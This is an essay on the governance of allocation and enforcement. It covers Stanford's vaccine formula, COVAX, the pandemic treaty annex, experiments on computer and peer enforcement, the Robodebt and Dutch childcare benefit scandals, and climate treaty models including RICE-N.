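Stanford Medicine received its first 5,000 doses of the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020 and used an algorithm to decide which staff to vaccinate first. Seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still in training, were selected, Michigan Public (2020) reported. Many residents were regularly treating Covid patients. Residents and fellows protested, some of them shouting abuse at the algorithm. About 100 attended, and a hospital director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire (2020).

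PBS (2020) describes the algorithm as a rules-based formula that combined job-based variables, public health guidance and employee-based variables such as age. It involved no machine learning. Each worker received a score, and those with the highest scores went first. Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for *MIT Technology Review*, told Marketplace that it was not that complex.

ProPublica's investigation, published in Route Fifty as *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), reported that residents were at a disadvantage because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. Residents rotate between departments, so the formula could not assign them the risk of a single unit.

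An empty field can make a large difference to a worker's score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker gets 0.01 points per year of age and up to one more point for the risk in their unit.

| Worker | Age points | Unit points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist aged 68, working from home | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Resident aged 29, location blank | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| The same resident, with the emergency department entered | 0.29 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

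The radiologist gets credit for the department's risk without going there, while the resident who takes a risk every day gets none. Filling in one field reverses their ranking. The comparison comes from a complaint, quoted by Government Technology, that wealthy older staff working from spacious houses ranked above young residents in the emergency department.

Correcting the blank field would not have settled how much age should count. A 68-year-old who catches Covid is far more likely to die than a 29-year-old, so a hospital that only wanted to prevent deaths among its staff might put some older people first even if they worked from home. A hospital that wanted to protect patients and keep its wards open would start with the people at the bedside. Setting the points for age means choosing between those aims, and Stanford made that choice without involving the people it affected most. Residents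 did not know how the hospital was distributing vaccines, and one resident, Angela Primbas, said that residents, senior doctors, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, The Stanford Daily).

Koster and colleagues' experiments made a good case for simple formulas, because people can understand and check them. But Stanford's residents had not seen the hospital's formula, so simplicity would have helped them only if the hospital had published the rule and the resulting list before vaccinations started. Anyone could then have noticed that a list with only seven residents was wrong, even without understanding the arithmetic.

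The hospital could also blame the formula. Marketplace's interviewer asked whether officials were blaming algorithms for inequality that was already built in. People at Stanford had chosen the inputs and weights, so "the algorithm didn't work" meant that their own rule had produced a result they could not defend. Stanford Medicine apologised, dropped the formula and gave more doses to frontline residents. It could do so within days because one organisation controlled both the rule and the doses, and because the people it had passed over could gather outside and demand an answer.

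### COVAX and the doses it did not receive

COVAX set out to solve a collective action problem among states. If every government bought vaccines only for itself, the richest would outbid the rest, and health workers in poorer countries would wait while healthy young adults in richer ones were vaccinated. According to the medical charity MSF (2022), COVAX was meant to pool donors' money with payments from richer countries, invest in several vaccines at once and use its size to negotiate prices. It would then allocate doses under the Fair Allocation Framework of the World Health Organization (WHO).

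The framework's first phase shared doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20 percent of its people. If 12 million doses arrived for two countries with populations of 10 million and 50 million, the smaller would get 2 million and the larger 10 million. The second phase would give priority to countries at greater risk. The first phase can fairly be criticised for ignoring where the virus was spreading fastest, but governments could easily check its rule, and none could claim that it favoured a rival.

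The supply never matched the plan:

| COVAX supply in 2021 | Doses |
|---|---|
| Original aim for the year | 2 billion |
| Forecast in June | 1.9 billion |
| Forecast in September | About 1.4 billion |
| Delivered by early October | About 330 million |
| Shipped by mid-November | About 435 million |

The forecasts come from Paton's *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target* (2021), and the October figure comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021). Dental Tribune calculated that, as of mid-November, COVAX needed to deliver close to a billion doses in six weeks to meet even its reduced target. It passed a billion in January 2022 and had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. In a pandemic, a dose that arrives two years late is worth much less than one that arrives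 on time. The Conversation reported in 2021 that low-income countries had administered an average of three doses per 100 people, and high-income countries more than 120.

One reason was that rich countries had already bought much of the vaccine supply. By November 2020, high-income countries with 14 percent of the world's population had signed advance agreements for 51 percent of the supply, according to an article on Medical Xpress (April 2021). Even if everyone else had received all the remaining doses, the high-income countries would have had more than six times as many per person.

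These purchases did not necessarily break any promise. An expert told the Lowy Institute that COVAX appealed to rich countries making their own deals partly as a hedge in case those deals fell through or a vaccine failed against a new variant. The incentives resemble those in the public goods game. Any government that can afford to buy directly is safer doing so, whatever other governments do. It gets its doses sooner if the others rely on COVAX, and it avoids a long wait if they buy directly and leave COVAX short. The formula therefore applied only to the doses that richer countries had not already taken.

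The Lowy Institute reported forecasts that those countries would have a cumulative surplus of 1.06 billion doses by the end of 2021. That is almost twice the gap between COVAX's original aim and its September forecast. The surplus arose partly because each government had sensibly ordered several vaccines before knowing which would work. Keeping the spare doses for so long caused the waste. In April 2021 WHO was asking rich countries to donate 10 million doses immediately, and Medical Xpress found that none had committed to do so.

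Export limits were the other main cause. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which was due to supply more than a billion doses in 2021. When infections surged in India that spring, the government kept the vaccines for its own population. Medical Xpress reported delays to some 90 million doses intended for 64 countries in March and April, and The Conversation later put India's total exports to COVAX at only 20 million. The decision is hard to call simply selfish, since people were dying in India and the government was accountable to them rather than to COVAX.

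COVAX's own account on ReliefWeb blamed export bans, the priority that manufacturers and countries gave to bilateral deals, difficulty expanding production, and late applications for regulatory approval. It told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its estimates relied on information from manufacturers, and that their delays meant it could not always give countries much notice of deliveries. The Bureau, as summarised by Dental Tribune, took the harsher view that COVAX had failed to assert control over its supplies. Both accounts can be true, because COVAX could have negotiated firmer contracts and still been unable to make a government release vaccines at its border.

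Better software could have forecast deliveries more accurately, giving health ministries time to prepare clinics and staff. An AI planner in charge of allocation could also have saved some lives by replacing the 20 percent rule with a better one. But it would have had the same 435 million doses to divide by November 2021, and it would not have obtained any from countries that had decided to keep theirs.

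### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments wrote a treaty to try to handle the next pandemic better. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot yet implement it because they have not agreed on an annex about pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). The annex would commit countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

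A country that finds a new virus has to hand over the sample or sequence at the start of an outbreak, but the vaccines promised in return come months later, when every government wants them. After COVAX, poorer countries have good reason to doubt that promise. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other states at talks in November 2026, insisted that access and benefits were inseparable. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, also describes the group's proposed "federated model". Countries or regions would hold pathogen materials and data themselves, and a manufacturer would get access only after accepting a data agreement with them and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

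James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, doubts that controlling the pathogen gives countries much leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that manufacturers can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical, and that restricting access would slow the research everyone needs. He would enforce benefit sharing when a company seeks authorisation for a product or sells it, because governments have real power over manufacturers at that stage. Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, answered the first of these points at the November talks. It said that a sequence being available somewhere is different from timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules, and that countries will share quickly once they can see what they will get in return.

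Love is probably right about where the leverage lies. But his plan relies on the governments that control the largest markets, several of which bought far more than their share in 2021. During a pandemic, such a government would have to threaten to withhold a working vaccine from its own voters because the manufacturer had not supplied other countries. The threat would be more believable if the conditions of sale were fixed beforehand, for example by setting aside part of every batch, but someone would still have to enforce them, which is also a problem for climate agreements.

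Negotiators have been unable to agree on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) since July 2025. In September 2026 they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and who its advisory group would report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were fairly optimistic about convergence, and that some saw no reason to rush given the stakes. The November round also ended without a finished text, but member states reaffirmed that they would complete the annex for the May 2027 World Health Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

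An AI mediator could have helped the officials running the talks, who held informal meetings in October to draft wording for the November round. But the dispute between the Africa Group and its opponents is not mainly about wording. Countries that waited for vaccines in 2021 want guaranteed access to vaccines before they share a pathogen, and only the governments and companies that will hold the next vaccine can provide that guarantee.

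## AI that monitors and punishes free riders

Fishing quotas, taxes and treaties to share vaccines all depend on someone detecting and penalising breaches. AI could make this much cheaper by checking camera footage from every boat, comparing every benefit claim with tax records, or estimating countries' emissions from satellite images. In the public goods game, players keep their tokens because they face no penalty for doing so, and an enforcer with good information could impose one. But an AI that decides and enforces holds the highest degree of delegated power, and it can mistakenly punish people who have done nothing wrong.

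### How large a fine has to be

A player in the four-player game gains 0.6 by keeping a token instead of contributing it. If the chance of detection is *p* and the fine is *f* per token, a player who cares only about money will contribute when

*p* × *f* is at least 0.6.

If detection is certain, a fine of 0.6 per token kept is enough to deter free riding. The fine must be at least 1.2 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and at least 6 if it is 10 percent, which comes to 120 for a player who keeps all 20 tokens. An authority that detects few breaches can still deter people by setting very high fines. With better monitoring, it can use low fines, like the mild first penalties in the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied.

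False accusations weaken deterrence because they penalise contributors too. If the enforcer wrongly fines contributors with probability *q*, contributing only lowers a player's risk of a fine from *p* to *q*, so (*p* − *q*) × *f* must be at least 0.6. With *p* at 50 percent and *q* at 5 percent, the minimum fine rises from 1.2 to 1.33. If the enforcer were as likely to fine contributors as free riders, no fine, however large, would deter free riding.

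When the threat of punishment deters free riders, the enforcer seldom has to punish anyone. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-round game in which players could punish each other at a cost. Players used only about 2 to 4 percent of their opportunities to punish, but contributions were higher than in games without punishment.

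### Why most accusations can be false

Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 people, 1 percent of whom are breaking a rule. It catches 95 percent of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | People | Accused |
|---|---|---|
| In breach | 1,000 | 950 |
| Not in breach | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 |

About 84 percent of the accusations are false, even though the system correctly classifies 95 percent of innocent people and 95 percent of those who commit breaches. Innocent people outnumber the others 99 to 1, so wrongly accusing even 5 percent of them produces far more false accusations than there are breaches to find.

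The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 20 percent of people broke the rule, the same system would make 23,000 accusations, and 17 percent of them would be false. If deterrence reduced breaches to 0.1 percent of people, 98 percent of the accusations would be false. A system that performs well in a trial on a group with many offenders can therefore do badly when a government applies it to the whole population, or after people start obeying the rule.

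Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few offenders. Among 100,000 people, 1,000 of them free riders, raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would add 50 correct accusations, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.1 percent would prevent 4,851 wrong ones.

### When punishment costs more than it gains

Even accurate punishment uses up resources. Fines in these experiments destroy the money they take, and when players punish each other, the punisher also pays. Alsobay and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) found that letting players punish each other raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of their tokens but left groups worse off on average.

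On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, punishment reduced average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect varied with the rules of the game. Earnings rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one cluster of games and fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in another. A second round of experiments, with 8 to 12 repetitions of each game, found a similar range. Whether players could chat was the best single predictor of the effect, but it also changed how other features worked. For instance, longer games made punishment more useful, but how much more depended on whether players could chat.

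When players punish each other, they sometimes act out of spite or revenge and punish people who contributed. A central enforcer might avoid some of this waste. In an experiment by Fehr and a co-author, participants could move between groups with different institutions, including one in which only a judge elected by the members could punish. The judges almost never punished contributors. However, the most cooperative participants had moved there first and elected judges like themselves, so the judges had unusually willing groups.

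### Choosing between a computer and one's peers

People may be afraid to fine a neighbour, or may do it out of a grudge, and a computer enforcer avoids both problems. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) tested whether people would choose a computer as their enforcer, in an experiment with 475 participants at a university in Hangzhou, China.

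In the main version, players in groups of five each received 20 points per period and contributed all or none of them. Contributing left a player 12 points worse off overall, as in the four-player game. The groups tried two kinds of enforcement. Under peer enforcement, a player could spend one point to take four from another player. Under computer enforcement, a program fined every reported free rider 16 points, and each player paid 3 points per period for the service. After trying both, each group voted four times on which to use next.

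In some groups, the program that reported contributions had a 10 percent chance of misreporting each one, so a contributor could appear as a free rider or the reverse. The table shows how often groups chose the computer.

| Whose information contained errors | Groups choosing the computer (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | About 50 |
| The peers' only | More than 90 |
| The computer's only | About 30 |
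| Both | About 70 |

People moved towards whichever enforcer had better information. More surprisingly, the computer also gained support when both enforcers were equally unreliable (last row). Errors reduced earnings by about 12 percent under the computer and about 20 percent under peers, which explains part of the shift. Markussen and colleagues suggest two other reasons: some people hesitate to punish a neighbour who may be innocent, and some resent a wrongful fine more when it comes from a person who could have shown restraint. The published version, *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (2023), applies this to AI, arguing that reluctance to punish personally may lead people to hand morally difficult decisions to machines.

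The evidence for the last row is weaker than the headline figure suggests, because each condition had only 11 or 12 groups and the difference between 50 and 70 percent was not statistically significant overall. The preference for the computer was much clearer when only peers made errors.

The computer's errors nearly removed a selfish player's incentive to contribute. Free riders had a 90 percent chance of being fined 16 points and contributors had a 10 percent chance, so the average fine was 14.4 points for free riding and 1.6 for contributing. Contributing therefore saved an average of 12.8 points in fines and cost 12. With the same fine and an error rate above 12.5 percent, a selfish player would have done better to free ride. The designers knew the error rate and could set the fine accordingly, but the operator of a real system may discover the rate only after years of appeals.

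The program that Markussen and colleagues used contained no AI and applied one fixed rule that every player had read. At the end of each period, players learned whether the program had misreported them. By contrast, when a welfare agency wrongly accuses someone, that person usually has to find out what went wrong and then prove it.

### Mercy, discretion and learned punishments

People who break a rule may have their own reasons for preferring to be punished by a machine. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) describes a game in which four players were supposed to contribute all of their 200 points. Those who fell short chose whether a computer or a fifth participant would penalise them. In one version, both used the same table of penalties, so a player who contributed 100 lost 95 either way. In another, the penalty could be 95 or 150, and the computer picked at random while the human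 decided which to impose.

People who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a person to be angrier about a large breach. Participants rated human and computer penalties as about equally fair, except that a human who chose the milder penalty seemed fairer than a computer that drew it at random. Replacing human judges with a program may therefore lose some of the goodwill that a human's leniency earns, even if the average penalty stays the same.

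Machine learning would let an AI enforcer choose its own penalties. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* describes a project that tests whether people would grant an algorithm a monopoly on punishment. The researchers followed the method Koster and colleagues used for their AI planner, but trained the algorithm on simulated players to find the fines that produced the largest common good. For comparison, they also trained a network to imitate human managers.

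In the experiment, participants first play under a human or an algorithmic manager and then choose which kind of institution to join. The institute described this design and the simulations before it had results from real players. The simulations cannot answer the main question, because the simulated players learned how people respond to fines but not how people feel about who imposes them.

Economists at Wuhan University designed a trial closer to a social credit system, *Endogenous AI-tocracy* (Bai, Wei and Xue, 2023). They planned for 528 participants to play in groups of four, with two members receiving 40 tokens per round and two receiving 20. In some groups, the players rated each other's contributions and everybody saw the ranking. In others, an AI trained on those ratings gave the scores. In some versions, low scores led to deductions. In a second experiment, members voted on whether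 to adopt the AI's scoring, and one randomly chosen member's vote decided. The trial registry lists the study as completed but has no results or paper for it. In a related registered trial, *AI Empowerment or AI Replacement*, groups choose between two roles for AI, one of which is to score and penalise every member.

An AI that learns from players' ratings will also learn their prejudices, for example if they judge a poor member's contribution of 10 tokens more harshly than a rich member's 20. Scores can do harm even without such bias. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) found that people with low scores suffered most from these effects. Unlike a fine, which penalises a single breach, a public score affects a person's dealings with everyone who sees it.

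### The effect of choosing the rule

The same rule can work better when people have voted for it. This is hard to show, because groups that vote for penalties may contain more cooperative people, and members also learn from the result that others want to cooperate. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman avoided this problem in a 2010 experiment. Their groups voted on whether to play a game with or without a penalty for free riding. A computer then randomly determined whether the vote would count. If it didn't, the computer picked one of the two games at random.

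Of the groups that voted for the penalty, some got it through their vote and others had it imposed by the computer. The groups that got it through their vote cooperated more. Since both had voted the same way and played under the same rule, the researchers attribute the difference to the rule's democratic origin.

*Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Marcin, Robalo and Tausch, 2016) used the same method to study the person who punishes. Three players each held 70 points and contributed either all of them or none, and a fourth participant could fine those who contributed none. Free riding gained a player 28 points and the largest fine was 27, so a purely selfish player would have contributed nothing even when facing the largest fine.

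Among groups whose majority wanted a punisher, fines averaged 14 percent of the maximum (about 4 points) when the group got one through its vote, and 40 percent (about 11 points) when the computer imposed one. The milder fines were also more effective at getting free riders to contribute. Over 20 periods, however, contributions under the harsher fines caught up and then became higher, and overall efficiency ended up similar. Voting reduced the punishment that groups needed, which benefited the people who would have paid the fines, but imposed punishment could also sustain cooperation.

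Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman studied elected monitors outside the laboratory, in a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from producer cooperatives. In some groups the farmers elected one member to penalise low contributors, and in others a lottery picked the monitor. Groups with an elected monitor contributed more. Marcin and colleagues point out that the farmers had already seen each other play, so they may have elected people who were better at the job. The result therefore supports elections but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from legitimacy and how much from picking a good monitor. Voters choosing an AI enforcer would need comparable evidence, such as a record of its past accusations and how many proved correct.

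*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which voting on rules improved cooperation only if enforcement was certain to follow. The paper's own experiment suggests a way to enforce a rule without identifying offenders. Players saw unreliable signals of what each person had contributed but knew the group's total exactly. They could commit in advance to penalizing everyone if the total fell short of a target. Groups with this option contributed more and ended up better off than groups with no punishment or with ordinary peer punishment. The penalty had to be both collective and committed to in advance to have this effect.

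A fishery could also use a group penalty. Scales at the harbour measure the total catch fairly well, even if nobody can tell which boats fished at night. The crews could agree to close the fishery early if the total exceeded the quota, and would need no cameras or AI on board. But an early closure also penalizes crews who kept to the rule, so the scheme is defensible mainly where they agreed to that risk beforehand.

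People will also obey rules they had no part in choosing. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans were each shown 20 coins, worth 10 cents apiece, that vanished one per second. They could stop the loss at any time, but a rule required them to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds. Waiting cost them $1.20 and helped nobody, and there was no penalty for breaking the rule. Even so, 64.3 percent obeyed when they believed ChatGPT had set the rule, and 63.9 percent when they believed another person had.

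People don't seem to need special persuasion to take orders from an AI. Most people followed the rule even though it was pointless, which is a problem for anyone who treats compliance as a sign of legitimacy.

### Robodebt

In the experiments, participants who were wrongly fined lost a few points. Australia's government made the same kind of error with people's welfare payments in its Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until 2019. The government used it to find people whose benefits had been too high for their earnings.

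The tax office knew what people had earned over a year, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme's program divided annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported earning nothing while claiming benefits. Averaging turns the A$26,000 into A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850 that the person does not owe. (The benefit rule here is simplified.)

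The calculation used no machine learning, and a spreadsheet could have done it. It was reasonably accurate for people with steady earnings but wrong for people who moved in and out of work, the people unemployment benefits exist to help. Better AI could not have recovered fortnightly figures from an annual total. The government needed payslips or bank records, which its staff had previously requested from employers when a case looked doubtful.

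Robodebt left that work to the people accused. They received a letter about a discrepancy and had to show, sometimes with payslips several years old, that the average was wrong. If they did not reply or could not find the documents, the government based the debt on the average. Automation let the government go from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Averaging could not prove any of those debts, although some were numerically correct. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

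Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. The department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and from 2017 members of the administrative tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government applied each ruling only to the case it decided and did not appeal to a court, whose judgment would have applied to everyone. It kept raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient with legal aid, and conceded that her debt was invalid. A class action brought refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

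Democratic accounts of authority could support an enforcer that applies rules an elected parliament has made. Robodebt lacked that support because parliament had never allowed the government to treat average income as proof of a debt. The program replaced the legal test with this one, which was easier to automate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though the law and the officials who applied it caused much of the damage. Parents in the Netherlands receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

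An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" has a reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check. The model can also reinforce its own errors. If officials investigate more foreign parents, they will find more of their mistakes, and a model trained on those findings will flag more foreign parents. Greece's Eva system avoided a similar problem by continuing to test travellers on whom it had little data.

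Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros because of a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Suppose a couple's childcare cost €10,000 and they received €8,000 in benefits, but could prove payment of only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced their benefit a little. Until 2019 the tax authority demanded back the entire €8,000, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it had labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often without good evidence.

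Parents had to prove their claims were correct even though the authority would not tell them what was missing. Officials also did not need an algorithm to treat families as guilty by association. In one group of cases, they suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped benefits for its customers before establishing whether those families had done anything wrong.

Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000 as victims. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,100 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020, but it could not determine how many of those placements the scandal had caused.

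People outside the system exposed the errors. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, a lawyer for the parents kept pressing their cases, and journalists and two members of parliament forced the release of documents that the authority had withheld. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government then promised each affected parent at least €30,000. The case took far longer to resolve than the problem with Stanford's vaccine formula, because the parents were scattered, each thought the problem was theirs alone, and the authority had told the public that they were frauds.

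### Human review of automated accusations

A common safeguard is to have AI flag people and a human decide whether to punish them. In the earlier example, 4,950 of the 5,900 people accused were innocent. If officials investigated every case, confirmed all the real breaches and wrongly upheld 2 percent of the false accusations, they would punish 99 innocent people along with the 950 offenders. Innocent people would then make up about 9 percent of those punished, compared with 84 percent of those accused. At two hours per case, the investigations would require about seven full-time staff for a year.

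The benefit of human review comes from new evidence, such as a payslip or a conversation with the accused. An official who sees only the risk score, as in the Netherlands, has little basis for overruling the system. If officials approve every accusation, all 4,950 errors remain.

The public may not distinguish careful human review from token review. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought a decision by an algorithm was less fair than one by a human, but the gap vanished when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A government could reassure people by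 appointing human reviewers without giving them time to check the algorithm's recommendations.

The people most exposed to errors in automated enforcement may judge it differently from everyone else. In two studies with 2,449 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people were generally willing to trade some accuracy for faster welfare decisions by AI. A minority, largely older people on low incomes and people who claimed benefits, disliked the idea however well the system performed. The researchers argue that governments should give these groups' views special weight, because other people find it hard to imagine their position. In a simple majority vote on such a system, people who will never be accused could outvote those who are likely to be.

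Governments can also decide who goes without the disputed money until a case is settled. Under Robodebt and the Dutch rules, the accused had to pay or lose their benefits unless they could clear themselves. If the agency had to prove each breach before it took any money, a false alarm would cause an innocent person some worry and paperwork, and the agency would pay for the investigation. An agency that had to pay for investigating 4,950 false accusations would have a strong reason to buy a more accurate system.

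## Climate agreements between states

Australia's government could demand money from welfare claimants because it held their tax records and paid their benefits. No authority has that kind of power over states, and none controls the world's coal mines, gas wells and cattle. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own emissions target. The compliance committee can offer help to a government that misses its target but cannot fine it.

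A climate treaty lasts only if governments find it worth joining and keeping. The economist Scott Barrett called such treaties self-enforcing and published the best-known model of them in 1994.

### Why lasting treaties are small or shallow

In Barrett's model, a treaty is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Like the households that shared the cost of a filter, each country chooses whether to take part, but it also chooses how much to cut its emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last.

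Take ten identical countries. Every unit of cuts is worth 1 to each of them, whoever makes it, and a country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/2. If *Q* is the total of all cuts, the country's payoff is

*Q* − *q*²/2.

Suppose each unit of emissions cut gives every country a benefit of 1, and a country that has already cut *q* units can cut slightly more at a cost of about *q* per unit. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because beyond that the cost of cutting more exceeds its own benefit. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other, so in a treaty with *k* members, each cuts *k* units.

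| Members | Each member cuts | Total cuts | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A member of a four-country treaty gets 14, but would get 15.5 if it left and the other three stayed. A member of a three-country treaty gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. The largest stable treaty therefore has three members, and this limit would be the same with 190 countries. Other assumptions allow larger treaties, but Barrett found that treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

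Governments can get more countries to join by asking less of each. Suppose all ten countries agree to cut *m* units. A country that goes back to cutting 1 unit while the others still cut *m* gains (*m* − 1)²/2.

| Each country cuts | Total cuts | Each country's payoff | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 40.5 |

A week of bad headlines might lower a government's payoff by 0.5, but hardly by 40.5. Barrett later found a similar trade-off by asking which punishments countries would actually carry out. Countries can punish a defector by cutting their own emissions less, but this hurts them too, so only mild threats are credible, and mild threats support only modest targets. A shallow treaty can still be better. In this example, it achieves a total of 20, compared with 16 for the stable three-country treaty.

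Treaties can also change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Similar restrictions are harder to apply to carbon because almost every traded product involves some emissions.

Governments may reject even a shallow agreement. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, at least 32 countries rejected the final draft of the main political agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The objectors, who included the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries, complained particularly that the draft no longer mentioned fossil fuels and set no concrete targets for climate finance. The talks work by consensus, so a text weak enough for the most reluctant governments may offer the others too little. This problem cannot arise among Barrett's identical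 countries, because they all want the same thing.

### RICE-N and its negotiating regions

Barrett's model is simple enough to solve with algebra. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation for studying more realistic countries. It adds negotiation, trade and tariffs to RICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which regional economies emit greenhouse gases and the resulting warming damages their output. Each region in RICE-N is a separate AI agent that learns by trial and error to raise its own long-run welfare.

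Each step of the simulation covers five years. The regions first negotiate. Each region then decides how much to invest, how far to cut emissions and what to trade, within the limits of any agreement it has made. The simulation then updates the economy and the climate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the developers used learning agents instead of solving for the best plan because no central planner exists, there are too many possible proposals to search, each region sees only part of the situation, and each region's best strategy changes as the others learn.

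The developers' 2025 version compares two negotiation protocols. Under Bilateral Negotiation, each pair of regions exchanges offers of the form "I will cut this much if you cut that much". An accepted offer sets a minimum cut for both regions, and a region with several deals must meet the strictest. Under Basic Club, members commit to a minimum cut and put tariffs on goods from non-members. This protocol draws on Nordhaus's proposal for climate clubs and on the EU's carbon border charge.

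Compared with no negotiation, both protocols slowed warming for a small loss of output and spread emissions cuts and their costs more evenly between regions. The two protocols led to materially different climate and economic outcomes in the same underlying economy, which suggests that the choice of negotiating rules is itself a policy decision. The developers also warn that a uniform border tariff can work as a carbon tax on developing regions unless money or technology flows back to them.

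The main limit on these results is that the software holds regions to their promises. A region that has agreed to cut by 30 percent cannot choose 20 percent in the next stage. The simulation therefore shows what regions might promise if promises were binding, while the problem Barrett describes is that they are not. Tariffs are a more realistic form of pressure, but a real government would have to keep charging them even when they raised prices for its own voters.

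A simulated region also pursues one goal for decades, and its welfare formula includes nothing like an election or an industry lobby. Real governments change their minds, or lose office to people who disagree. In *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026) report that President Donald Trump announced in October 2026 that he was terminating his predecessor's methane regulations. The European Parliament had voted the week before to postpone the EU's methane rules by three years.

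Agents that learn together can settle into cooperation without finding a profitable way to cheat, so their cooperation does not prove that no such way exists. RICE-N is better suited to ruling out protocols than to showing that they work. If a protocol fails even when software enforces every promise, diplomats have little reason to try it.

### Tools for negotiators

Much of the work at a climate summit is reading. COP31 opened with more than 100 agenda items. On the fourth day, 44 had some sort of draft text and 48 had none, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026). A delegation of five would have had about 20 items per person, with many meetings held at once. Large delegations can send a specialist to each meeting.

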